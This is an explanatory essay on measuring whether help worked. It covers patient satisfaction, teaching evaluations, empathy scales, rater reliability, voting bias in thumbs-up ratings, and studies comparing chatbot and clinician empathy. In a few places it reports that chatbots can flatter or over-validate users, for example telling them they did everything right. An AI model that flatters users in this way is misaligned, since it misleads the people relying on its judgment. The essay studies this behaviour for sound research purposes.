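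Extra care is unlikely to account for all the additional deaths. Brenda Sirovich, a doctor who wrote a response to the study, pointed out that the 26% excess in deaths is much larger than the 12% excess in hospital admissions, in a passage quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *I can or can not get no satisfaction*. About 11% of patients went into hospital in a year and about 1% died, so the most satisfied group would have had roughly 12 more patients in hospital per 1,000 each year, and two or three more deaths. If hospital treatment caused all those deaths, it would have had to kill about one in five of the extra patients. Drugs and outpatient procedures could account for some of the deaths, but it is still implausible that extra care caused them all.

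Illness could produce the same result through confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both of the things researchers are comparing. Suppose that 1,000 patients in a group of 10,000 are seriously ill. They see their doctors often and come to depend on them, so 60% are highly satisfied, compared with 40% of the other 9,000. During the study, 20% of the seriously ill patients and 2% of the others die, and satisfaction has no effect on anyone's chance of dying.

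| | Highly satisfied | Less satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill patients | 600, of whom 120 die | 400, of whom 80 die |
| Other patients | 3,600, of whom 72 die | 5,400, of whom 108 die |
| Share of all patients who die | 4.6% | 3.2% |

The highly satisfied patients are over 40% more likely to die, purely because more of them are seriously ill.

Fenton and colleagues anticipated this objection. The most satisfied patients reported better health than the least satisfied. When the researchers left out patients who had both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases, the excess risk of death rose to 44%. That counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which chronically ill patients are grateful to their doctors. But the researchers' list of eight chronic diseases did not include cancer, and someone recently diagnosed with cancer might have been healthy the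 year before. Adjusting for general health and past spending would have caught only some of these cases. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), several of the same researchers acknowledged that the earlier study had included few deaths and that critics thought it might not have adjusted enough for illness.

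In the more favorable review, published in 2013, Doyle, Lennox and Bell counted 429 positive associations between patients' experience and the safety or effectiveness of their care, against 127 cases with no association. Negative associations were rare. The pattern held when clinicians or medical records supplied the outcome, with 29 positive associations against 11 cases of none, so it wasn't only due to contented patients describing themselves as healthy. One likely reason is that patients follow treatment more often when they understand their doctors. A meta-analysis in the review linked good communication to adherence in 125 of 127 studies.

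A count like this can make the evidence look stronger than it is. It gives a tiny association the same weight as a large one, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find something. An update on safety by King, Ainley and colleagues (2026), *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, is less encouraging. Of 30 studies, seven found consistent positive associations, six found none and 17 had mixed results. The researchers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Even so, where there was an association, better experience always went with better safety. (The researchers work for a charity that provides patient surveys, so they have an interest in the value of surveys.)

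Both findings could be correct, because the studies often compared different things. Fenton and colleagues compared individual patients, whose illnesses vary widely, while many of the other studies compared hospitals. A hospital with enough nurses can answer call bells promptly and prevent falls, so its patients are more satisfied and safer. If the hospitals treat similar patients, differences in illness mostly average out and differences in care become easier to see. Among individuals, illness can easily have a larger effect than good care.

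The relationship between satisfaction and benefit also depends on what the survey covers. The four communication questions in Fenton's study cover things that patients observed, but not whether a treatment was necessary or safe. A doctor who listens carefully and explains a needless operation clearly and respectfully can get full marks. Hospital surveys often cover things closer to safety, such as whether staff controlled the patient's pain. In one study that King and colleagues reviewed, satisfaction with pain control and with getting help was related to the rate of safety incidents, but satisfaction with explanations of medicines and with discharge information was not.

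King and colleagues suggest that specific questions may detect links with safety that overall ratings miss. All six studies that found no association used only overall ratings, but so did five of the seven that found consistent associations, which weakens the contrast. In two other studies, scores that combined several questions were related to safety even though most or all of the individual questions were not. Combining questions reduces random error, so a survey may need several specific questions about the same thing.

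### Students who like a course and struggle in the next one

Universities use student evaluations to decide which teachers to promote, on the assumption that students learn more from teachers they rate highly. The best evidence for this assumption used to come from large courses in which different teachers taught separate sections but all students took the same exam. Researchers correlated each section's average rating of its teacher with its average exam mark. Meta-analyses from the 1980s found small to moderate positive correlations.

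*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) reanalysed this work and attributed the correlations to small studies and selective publication. Studies with few course sections had reported moderate or large correlations, while those with many had found little or none. The paper's updated meta-analysis found no significant relation between ratings and learning.

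Small studies could have misled people because of how statistical significance works. By the usual standard, a correlation has to be at least .63 to be significant in a study of ten sections, but only .20 in a study of 100. If researchers or journals set aside results that aren't significant, the only small studies published will be those with very large correlations, most of them partly due to luck. A meta-analysis that includes these studies will find a relation even if none exists.

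The exam at the end of a course is itself an incomplete measure of learning. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, followed students at the United States Air Force Academy into later courses. The academy suited the study unusually well because it assigned students to core-course teachers at random, so a popular teacher couldn't attract the ablest students. Everyone in a course had the same syllabus and exam, and the students then had to take more advanced courses, where their marks showed how useful the earlier teaching had been.

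Teachers whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get good evaluations, but students of the highly rated teachers tended to do worse in later courses. In introductory calculus, students of less experienced teachers did better in that course but worse in later ones than students of more experienced teachers. Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced teachers may have kept closely to the exam material, while the others taught more broadly and gave students a deeper understanding.

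This explanation is plausible, but the random assignment shows only that the teachers made the difference, not which of their habits did. A military academy with a fixed curriculum is also unusual, and at other universities the relation between ratings and later learning might be weaker or positive. Students also know things that exams don't measure, such as whether the teacher turned up on time, marked work promptly or treated them with contempt. A department that wants to know these things should ask students, but if it promotes teachers on overall ratings, it may reward those whose students are least prepared for the following year.

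### When recipients judge well

Across these cases, people judged best when they could see the result, it came soon, they knew what would have happened without the help, and they were asked about something they had witnessed. The air force students met the first two conditions for the introductory exam, and their ratings tracked how well they had been taught for it. They could not see how they would do in the next course, so their ratings were no guide to that.

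The hardest part of judging whether help worked is usually knowing what would have happened without it. This is easier when the problem doesn't normally go away by itself. Someone who has had a stiff shoulder for ten years and can lift her arm an hour after treatment has good reason to credit the treatment. Someone with frequent migraines can compare the attacks she treated with those she didn't, although the pill may seem more effective than it is if she tends to take it when an attack is mild. Most people go through a bereavement, a divorce or a change of career too few times to make such a comparison.

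Patients can often report accurately what happened to them. In two studies that Doyle and colleagues reviewed, patients' accounts of adverse events in hospital agreed with the medical records. But in another, medical reviewers classified only 2% of patient-reported errors as real clinical errors, and attributed most of the rest to misunderstandings or to problems with behavior or communication. The reviewers may have been too ready to excuse their colleagues, but many of the patients had probably seen something real, such as a rude nurse or an unexplained change of tablets, and then drawn a medical conclusion that they weren't qualified to draw. A patient can say whether anyone explained the change of tablets, but usually can't judge whether the medication was correct.

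The same conditions determine how well users can judge a chatbot's help. Someone who asks it to repair a spreadsheet formula can see within a minute whether the formula works, and she knows that it didn't work before. Her thumbs-up is good evidence that the chatbot helped, unless the formula contains an error that shows up only in next month's figures. If she asks whether to leave her job, she can't judge the advice any better than the woman who asked about her quarrel, but she can accurately report whether the chatbot asked about her savings before telling her to resign.

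## Choosing the questions and the number of ratings

Anyone who collects user ratings has to decide what to ask and how many answers to gather before trusting the average. For example, a user can report whether a chatbot asked about her savings before telling her to quit her job, but a thumbs-up button doesn't collect that information. Psychologists and doctors have studied both problems for decades, and most of what they learned applies to chatbots.

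### The questionnaires

The Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, the source of most client ratings in research on therapists' empathy, has 64 statements in its current full version. Sixteen concern empathy, such as "wants to understand how I see things". The client rates each statement from −3 (strongly untrue) to +3 (strongly true), with no neutral option. Rating 64 statements is a lot to ask of someone who has just finished a therapy session, so researchers have also produced versions with 40 and 12 statements.

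The Scottish doctor Stewart Mercer and his colleagues developed a shorter patient questionnaire, the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, in general practice. Its ten items complete the question "How was the doctor at...", with phrases such as "making you feel at ease" and "really listening". Patients rate each item from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), so the total runs from 10 to 50. Mercer (2020) reports in *Measuring and Enhancing Empathic, Patient-Centred Care* that interviews with patients in affluent and deprived areas shaped the wording, and that each item has an explanation. In the version UC San Diego reproduces, the explanation for "making a plan of action with you" mentions discussing the options and involving patients as much as they want. In a pilot of the final version, CARE scores correlated .84 with the Barrett-Lennard empathy score, so the two questionnaires evidently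 measure much the same thing.

In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people rated a chatbot on the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, which has ten statements with sliders from 0 to 100. The statements include "The chatbot understood my needs", "The chatbot expressed emotions" and "I trusted the chatbot". The total score is hard to interpret because a chatbot could raise it by claiming to be sad, and a user may trust a chatbot for its accuracy without finding it empathetic.

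For the SENSE-7 dataset, Suh and colleagues wrote one statement for each of their seven dimensions, such as "The agent demonstrates curiosity and attention toward my experiences." Users rated each reply from "very poor" to "very good" or marked it "not applicable". Users considered empathy applicable to only 46% of the replies, since many conversations were about ordinary work tasks. Without the "not applicable" option, they would have had to rate empathy in the other 54% as well.

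Most of these items describe something good, so a user asked only about understanding and care has nowhere to report that the chatbot brushed her off. Crasta, Rogge and colleagues (2025), in *PRI Handout*, present a scale in which eight of the 16 statements describe failures, such as "dismissed my concerns too easily". Researchers score the two halves separately. Statements about failures would suit chatbots, because one poor reply can spoil a user's view of a whole conversation. But the scale's developers tested it on partners, friends and relatives, so it would need testing again on chatbots.

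Asking about flattery would also help, because a user who answers only questions about empathy may give a flattering chatbot high marks for understanding her. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants answered 16 items about a chatbot's sycophancy and a separate 12-item questionnaire about its empathy.

### Consistent answers from one person

Researchers usually report a questionnaire's internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who rate one item highly also rate all the others highly. A retest correlation compares the scores the same people give on two occasions.

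| Questionnaire | Items | Internal consistency | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett-Lennard, empathy part of the 64-item version | 16 | .82 (average of several studies) | .83 (average of several studies) |
| Barrett-Lennard, short version | 12 | .91 | .87 after a week |
| CARE, Chinese version | 10 | .95 | – |
| SENSE-7, whole conversation | 7 | .94 | – |
| SENSE-7, single reply | 7 | .96 | – |

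All these figures are high by the usual standards, but a very high alpha can also be a sign of redundant questions. Suh and colleagues concluded from theirs that the seven dimensions may reflect one underlying judgment. The researchers who shortened the Barrett-Lennard questionnaire also found that a single general impression explained most of the variation in the answers, so they advised against separate scores for empathy, warmth and genuineness. The halo effect may be partly responsible.

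Separate items can still be useful. Users rated at least one dimension poor and another good in 8% of the replies they rated on all seven SENSE-7 dimensions. A developer trying to find out what went wrong would learn more from these replies than from those with seven identical ratings.

Short scales can also fail in the opposite way. *Empathic Prompting* (2025) reports an alpha of only .48 for a three-question chatbot safety scale, and attributes this to the small number of questions, the differences between them and the small number of participants. The individual answers may have been accurate, but adding them up produced a score with no clear meaning.

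A single question avoids that problem, but it can cover some qualities better than others. Suh and colleagues compared users' ratings of a reply's overall empathy with their ratings on each dimension. Agreement was highest for recognising feelings (.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level) and lowest for remembering earlier details (.54), so a chatbot that forgot what the user had said could keep a fairly good overall score. One question is usually enough for a concrete matter, such as whether a formula worked, but whether a user felt understood is vaguer and is better measured with several, preferably from a tested scale. Some studies that compare AI with doctors rely on invented questions, which can look just as sensible as tested ones.

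### How many people to ask

Patients can each answer all ten CARE questions consistently and still disagree with one another about the same doctor. To measure how well scores distinguish between doctors, researchers calculate an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between doctors.

Matsuhisa, Takahashi and colleagues analyzed scores from 252 patients of nine doctors at a Japanese university hospital in *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability* (2018). The variance (the square of the standard deviation) was 6.9 between doctors and 66.0 between patients of the same doctor. One patient's score therefore had a reliability of 6.9/(6.9 + 66.0), or about 0.1, as a measure of the doctor.

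Some of the other 90% reflects real differences between consultations. The doctor may have listened carefully to one patient and hurried the next, and both may have reported this correctly. A single CARE form can therefore be a poor guide to what the doctor is usually like, even if it describes one consultation well.

Averaging helps because differences between patients partly cancel out, while the doctor's contribution stays the same. If one rating has reliability *r*, a share *r* of the variance comes from the doctor and 1 − *r* from everything else. Averaging *k* independent ratings divides the second part by *k*. The reliability of the average is then *r*/(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

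reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If one rating has a reliability of .20, ten ratings together have a reliability of 2/2.8, or .71. Sixteen ratings reach 3.2/4, or .80, which researchers often treat as the target. The number of ratings needed to reach that target rises steeply as single ratings get less reliable.

| Reliability of one rating | Reliability of ten averaged | Ratings needed for .80 |
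|---|---|---|
| .20 | .71 | 16 |
| .10 | .53 | 36 |
| .05 | .34 | 76 |
| .01 | .09 | 396 |

Matsuhisa and colleagues found that 38 patients per doctor were enough for the Japanese doctors, while Mercer recommends about 50, based on Scottish data. Matsuhisa and colleagues point out that the Scottish figure was for the doctor who needed the most patients, and that their own figure would be 53 by the same method. *The Chinese-version of the CARE Measure reliably differentiates between doctors* (Mercer, Fung and colleagues, 2011) reports that 15 to 20 patients per doctor were enough for 20 doctors in Hong Kong.

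The questionnaire was much the same in each place, but the doctors differed. The Hong Kong group ranged from doctors with no training in family medicine to a specialist. Their average scores ran from 24.1 to 45.9, and differences that big are easier to detect. Among the Hong Kong doctors with the most training, it took about 30 patients to reach a reliability of .80. A published number of raters therefore applies only to helpers who differ about as much as those in the original study.

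Even a reliability of .80 is not enough to separate doctors with similar average scores. With 38 patients each, two Japanese doctors would need averages almost four points apart for the difference to be statistically significant, and seven of the nine had averages between 34.8 and 39.2. The scores could distinguish the best-rated doctor from the worst but could not rank most of the others.

AI models may be even harder to tell apart. If differences between models account for only 1% of the variation in users' ratings, each model needs nearly 400 ratings to reach a reliability of .80. A popular chatbot can collect that many in minutes, but a researcher who pays 30 people to try each model would have far too few.

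The same arithmetic can show whether to add questions or people. If the Japanese questionnaire had the same internal consistency as the Chinese one (.95), then by a rough calculation, asking each patient one typical CARE question instead of ten would raise the number of patients needed from 38 to about 57. This assumes the aim is only to compare doctors on one overall quality, but it is a good argument for very short surveys in products with many users.

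Several ratings from the same person give less information than the same number from separate people. The 695 conversations in SENSE-7 came from 109 users, each of whom talked with a single model about six times. Stable differences between users accounted for roughly 29% of the variation in ratings that the researchers' other variables left unexplained. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of ratings by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number per person and ρ is that share. For comparing models, the 695 conversations gave about as much information as 270 from separate users.

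### Noise hides real relations

Unreliable ratings also make it harder to find out whether well-rated help does people any good. Suppose the correlation between how good users find a chatbot's help and how they are doing a month later would be .40 if researchers could measure both perfectly. In practice, both measures contain random error, which weakens the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

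If the true correlation is .40 and the reliabilities are .50 for the rating and .80 for the outcome, the observed correlation is .40 × √(.50 × .80), or about .25. A study of 50 people would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .40 but only about a 40% chance of detecting one of .25. The researchers could easily conclude that ratings are unrelated to outcomes when the problem is actually a vague question.

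Researchers sometimes reverse the formula, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. This estimate can be badly wrong if the same user supplied both the rating and the outcome, because the division would also enlarge any inflation caused by the shared source. Researchers also have to use the right kind of reliability. Internal consistency reflects only disagreement among one person's answers to different questions, so it would miss, for example, changes in her answers from one day to the next.

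### Experts, lay raters and language models

Developers often have a language model score transcripts, which is much cheaper than paying people. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) compared such scores with those of three communication experts and a large group of lay raters. The raters judged 200 text conversations in which one person tried to support another who had a problem, using 21 questions from four existing or new rating schemes.

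The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was .58 between experts, .60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and .33 between the experts and lay raters. Agreement varied widely between questions, as this selection shows. Each figure for agreement between experts is the median of three pairs.

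| What the raters judged | Between experts | Experts and language model | Experts and lay raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | .77 | .74 | .34 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | .76 | .76 | .51 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | .70 | .69 | .37 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | .69 | .86 | .43 |
| Making the person feel understood | .60 | .53 | .20 |
| Making the person feel cared for | .55 | .60 | .14 |
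| Warmth, compassion or concern | .53 | .64 | .70 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | .49 | .17 | .12 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | .43 | .59 | .14 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person | .29 | .59 | .37 |

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and much less about whether a reply communicated understanding. More training might help. Kumar and colleagues gave raters little or none, and trained raters in other research have reached .73 on a similar measure of agreement.

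The language model did worst at judging whether a reply dismissed the person's emotions. The experts reached only moderate agreement on this question, and the model's agreement was far lower. A developer who used the model to screen for hurtful replies could miss many of them, even though its median looks as good as an expert's. The supporters in the study were people, so the results don't show how well a model judges replies written by another model or by itself.

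Lay raters were more generous than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different. Experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as common to everyone. One lay rater agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, showed understanding or encouraged the person to say more. Averaging several lay raters' scores did not raise their agreement to the experts' level. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging gives a more reliable measure only of what the raters share, and these raters seem to have shared a more lenient idea of empathy.

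The experts' ratings were not necessarily more accurate than the lay raters'. For six of the questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had received the support. These recipients agreed more with the lay raters (median weighted kappa of .33) than with the experts (.11). The researchers suspect that recipients and lay raters were both simply generous, which could explain the difference because weighted kappa is higher when raters use the same part of the scale. Still, experts who agree well with each other may be poor judges of whether the recipient felt understood.

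Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, says in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* that language models have learned the patterns of empathic expression from many examples. This might explain why they can identify those patterns in a transcript. He also warns that chatbots can over-validate people, for instance by telling them they did everything right.

### When nearly everyone gives high marks

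A scale has a ceiling effect when so many people choose the top marks that it can't distinguish good help from better help. SENSE-7 has this problem. Of the 672 conversations that the researchers could anonymise, 604 had an average rating that rounded to "good" or "very good", and only 20 had one that rounded to "poor" or "very poor".

Ceiling effects also make automatic judges look better than they are. A language model guessed the SENSE-7 users' ratings on a five-level scale with 49% accuracy. Users rated 314 of the 672 conversations "very good", so a program that always answered "very good" would have been right 47% of the time. The model's ranking of the conversations did contain some information about what users thought, but its accuracy barely reflects that.

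The Hong Kong patients used much more of the scale. On average, 16% chose "excellent" for an item and 18.5% chose "poor" or "fair". The visits lasted about five and a half minutes and most patients hardly knew the doctor, so they may have had less to praise. The labels may also have spread out the ratings, since CARE has three favorable levels ("good", "very good" and "excellent") and SENSE-7 has only two above its neutral middle. A developer whose users are mostly satisfied could add levels at the top, ask about specific failures or have people compare two answers.

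Because people use the same scale differently, a comparison can also depend on who rates which model. Suppose Ana gives model X a 7 and model Y a 6, while Ben gives X a 4 and Y a 3. Both prefer X by one point. But if Ana rates only Y and Ben rates only X, Y scores higher, 6 to 4. In SENSE-7, users who trusted AI more gave higher ratings, by about a fifth of a point for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, even after the researchers adjusted for the model and the kind of task.

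Having everyone rate both models removes most of this problem, because researchers can then compare each person's ratings with her own. If that isn't practical, they can assign people to models at random, so that generous and strict raters are spread about evenly across both groups. They can also subtract each person's average from her ratings. But a low average may mean that the chatbot really serves her badly, and subtracting it would remove that information.

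### Who bothers to vote

The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't help when the people who leave ratings differ systematically from those who don't. Suppose 100,000 people use model A and 80% are satisfied, while another 100,000 use model B and 85% are satisfied. For each model, 1% of satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 3% of dissatisfied users for A and 5% for B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
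| Satisfied users | 80,000 | 85,000 |
| Thumbs-up (1% of them) | 800 | 850 |
| Dissatisfied users | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 600 (3%) | 750 (5%) |
| Thumbs-up as a share of votes | 57% | 53% |

Model B satisfies more people but gets the lower score, perhaps because its failures are rarer but more infuriating, or because its thumbs-down button is easier to find. The percentages would not change if each model had ten million users.

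The odds of a thumbs-up among the votes equal the odds that a user is satisfied, multiplied by the ratio of the satisfied users' voting rate to the dissatisfied users' rate. For A, that is 4 × 1/3, or 1.33. For B, it is 5.67 × 1/5, or 1.13. If dissatisfied users of B had also voted at 3%, B would have scored 65%, higher than A, although both scores would still have been far below the true shares of satisfied users. In this example, B scores lower than A once more than 4.25% of B's dissatisfied users vote.

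Thumbs-ups are therefore safer for comparing a model with itself over a short period than for comparing different models, but only if the buttons, the users and their reasons for voting stay the same. They are a poor estimate of how many people are satisfied. Based on Model A's 1,400 votes alone, the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 0.8%, if everyone who didn't vote was dissatisfied, to 99.4%, if they were all satisfied.

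A high response rate narrows that range. In Hong Kong, student helpers approached consecutive patients straight after their appointments, promised them anonymity and read the questions aloud when necessary, and 84% took part. If 85% of the people who answer such a survey are satisfied, the figure for everyone asked must be between 71% and 87%. An AI company could pick a small random sample of conversations and work hard to get an answer about each one. This would measure overall satisfaction better than a much larger number of volunteered votes.

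The sample would also have to include people who gave up halfway. Of the 151 users who had submitted at least one conversation, Suh and colleagues analysed the 109 who had completed at least five conversations and an exit survey. The other 42 may have been busy, or they may have disliked the chatbot. In the Japanese study, doctors could leave out patients whose condition they thought the survey might affect, such as people with an anxiety disorder. Those patients might have had the most to say about whether the doctor put them at ease.

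## Reading studies that compare AI and human empathy

Several studies have reported that AI systems are more empathetic than doctors and other professionals. In most of them, raters judged a chatbot's written reply to be more empathetic than a person's. How much we can conclude from this about chatbots and professionals depends on four details.

- Who gave the ratings? A recipient can say whether she felt understood, but an observer can only say whether the reply looks understanding.
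- What did the raters read? It may have been a single message or a whole conversation, and one side may have written far more than the other.
- What was the human writer trying to do? A doctor who answers strangers for free between appointments probably isn't trying to write the most comforting reply she can.
- Did the raters know who had written each reply? People who use a chatbot usually know what it is, but most of these studies hid it.

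### Doctors on Reddit

Ayers and colleagues published the best-known comparison in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2023. They took 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs and had ChatGPT answer them too. Licensed health professionals then compared the replies without knowing who had written them. According to Quartz, they judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians', and preferred ChatGPT's reply 78.6% of the time.

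Professionals, not the people who had posted the 195 questions, rated the answers. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues found that experts' ratings can be a poor match for recipients' ratings.

The raters also read replies of very different lengths. The physicians' median was 52 words and the chatbot's was 211. Quartz attributes the chatbot's advantage to this difference, which is plausible, but the two medians can't prove it. Better evidence comes from a review by Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, which cites two studies where shorter chatbot replies got lower empathy ratings. In one of them, medical students rated answers to questions about plastic surgery. ChatGPT's replies beat those of the surgeons and their colleagues overall, but its brief replies were not significantly ahead. The study was small, so the brief replies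 may still have had a modest advantage. (A taste for long answers also affects rankings of AI models.)

Whether researchers should correct for length depends on what they want to compare. A longer reply has more room to acknowledge that someone is frightened, so if the aim is to compare what a forum user would actually receive, the extra length is part of what should be compared. For a comparison of what doctors and chatbots are capable of, the physicians needed more time or the chatbot needed a word limit.

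The physicians were volunteers with other patients to see, and they had no medical records or earlier conversations to consult. Many were presumably just trying to answer the medical question. A 2025 study in *PLOS Mental Health*, which Quartz also describes, gave the humans a better chance. Thirteen licensed therapists and ChatGPT-4 responded to written scenarios about couples, and 830 people rated the responses. They couldn't reliably tell which responses were ChatGPT's, and they scored those higher on warmth and connection. So doctors' hurry can't fully explain AI's higher ratings, although these raters were again observers and the couples were hypothetical.

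In the study by Ayers and colleagues, professionals who didn't know who wrote each reply rated ChatGPT's long replies as more empathetic than volunteers' short ones. This doesn't show that the people who asked the questions would have felt better understood by ChatGPT, especially if they had known a chatbot wrote the reply. More than half of ChatGPT's replies were still rated below "empathetic".

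### What an average of 0.87 means

Howcroft and colleagues found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots with health professionals. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot got significantly higher ratings for empathy. Both exceptions were in dermatology. The researchers could combine the results of 13 of the 15 studies, and the standardized mean difference was 0.87 in favor of ChatGPT (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

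A standardised mean difference is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. Researchers use it to combine studies that use different scales, since a gap of one point means more on a five-point scale than on a ten-point one. Howcroft and colleagues translate a standardised mean difference of 0.87 into a 73% chance that raters would find ChatGPT more empathetic than a human practitioner in a head-to-head comparison.

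To see where the 73% comes from, suppose that scores for human replies follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that scores for AI replies follow the same curve moved up to an average of 0.87. If we pick one reply of each kind at random and subtract the human score from the AI score, the difference averages 0.87. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

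The AI reply wins whenever the result is above zero. Zero lies 0.87/1.41, or about 0.62, standard deviations below the average result, and 73% of a bell curve lies above that point. In general,

chance that the AI reply scores higher = Φ(*d*/√2),

where *d* is the standardised mean difference and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. If the two kinds of reply were equally good, the chance would be 50%, so that is the figure to compare with 73%. On a five-point scale many pairs would tie, and the formula in effect counts half of the ties as wins.

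The 73% refers to pairs of replies scored by observers, not to the share of patients who would feel better understood by a chatbot. It is also an average of very different results, as a selection of the studies shows.

| Study | Standardised mean difference | Chance that the AI reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions, GPT-3.5 (the lowest result) | −0.99 | 24% |
| Emails about multiple sclerosis, GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
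| Clinic staff answering their own patients, GPT-4 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Average of 13 studies | 0.87 | 73% |
| Ayers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 91% |
| Patient complaints, GPT-4 (the highest result) | 2.08 | 93% |

Chance does not explain about 97% of the variation between the results. The confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20 measures uncertainty about the average, and is of little use for predicting what would happen in another clinic. Based on a rough calculation from the figures for the nine GPT-4 studies, the true difference in a similar new setting could be anywhere from about zero to 2.1.

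Some of the variation may come from what the human writers knew. Professionals replied to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. One was the dermatology study with the lowest result, and the other had the 0.48 in the table. A doctor who knows a patient can refer to last month's appointment, which a chatbot working from a single message can't do. But two studies are too few to establish that this knowledge affected the results, and the dermatologists' replies were compared with those of an older model.

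How empathy was measured may also affect the results. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, most often a single question. In one study, raters judged how "empathetic or friendly" the response was, although a friendly reply can fail to show any understanding of the person's concern. Only the multiple sclerosis study used a validated questionnaire, the CARE measure. ChatGPT's lead in that study was 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, the smallest of all the differences in its favor. The gap may be small because the questionnaire was better at separating empathy from a pleasant tone, but the study used replies to only four emails, so the choice of emails could explain it just as easily.

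All the raters were observers, including the patients, who read answers to questions that other people had asked. Reporting that "patients found the chatbot more empathetic" can obscure this. Different groups of observers also disagreed. In a study of questions about lupus, patients who read the English replies put ChatGPT ahead by 1.32 points out of ten, while rheumatologists saw almost no difference (0.13). With the Chinese replies, rheumatologists clearly favored ChatGPT (0.48), while the patients' preference for it was not significant (0.18).

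A later review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), pooled four studies and arrived at a similar average of 1.02. This isn't independent confirmation, because the review includes some of the same research, among it the Reddit study and the emails about multiple sclerosis. (It also reports an odds ratio of about 9.8 for the Reddit study. That number is just 45.1% divided by 4.6%. The odds ratio would be about 17.)

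### Separating the words from the label

When raters don't know who wrote a reply, their ratings can reflect only the effect of the words. Chatbot users usually know they are talking to an AI, which might change how the same words feel to them.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested both effects on recipients. Each participant described a complex situation in their own life and received a reply written by either Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, or a person. Regardless of who wrote the reply, the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from a person. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports that the AI-written replies in this study scored higher on every measure, including how heard and understood people felt. But people gave lower ratings to replies they believed were from an AI.

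Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used the same design with outside readers. In their first experiment, 641 people rated relationship advice, half of it by human writers and half by GPT-4. The researchers told some readers that a person had written all of it, told others that an AI had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. These are the average ratings of overall quality, out of five.

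| | "By a person" | No label | "By an AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really by a person | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| Really by GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

The effect of the words is the difference between the rows under the same label. It is 0.49 in the left column and 0.39 in the right, or 0.44 on average. The effect of the label is the difference between the columns for the same text, and it averages 0.17.

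A study that hides the author would report the middle column, where GPT-4 leads by 0.48. But someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or a person will know who is answering, so the relevant figures for her are 3.91 for GPT-4 and 3.64 for the person, a lead of 0.27. With accurate labels, the AI's lead always equals the average effect of the words minus the average effect of the label, here 0.44 − 0.17. In a second experiment, with 500 readers and more prominent labels, both effects were larger, at 0.59 and 0.31, but the lead with accurate labels was almost the same, at 0.28.

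Festor and colleagues' figures suggest a small penalty for the AI label, although they concluded that there was little evidence of one. They required stronger evidence than usual (a *p*-value below .01 instead of .05), and the label's effect on quality in the first experiment would have met the usual standard. Readers in that experiment also rated three aspects of empathy, and the average was lower under the AI label in all eight comparisons between the two labels. The comparisons aren't independent, since the same readers supplied all the ratings, but such a consistent pattern would be odd if the label had no effect. The researchers had also picked texts that earlier readers thought sounded human, which may have made the AI label less convincing.

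In all eight cases, the average without a label was closer to the average under the human label than to the average under the AI label. Readers who aren't told who wrote a text may assume that a person did. If so, the effect of the label persists in a "blind" comparison, because the AI's text benefits from being taken for a person's.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 people, that isolated the effect of who people believe wrote a reply. Participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-generated replies, which the researchers attributed either to an AI or to a human. People found the replies more empathic when they believed a human had written them.

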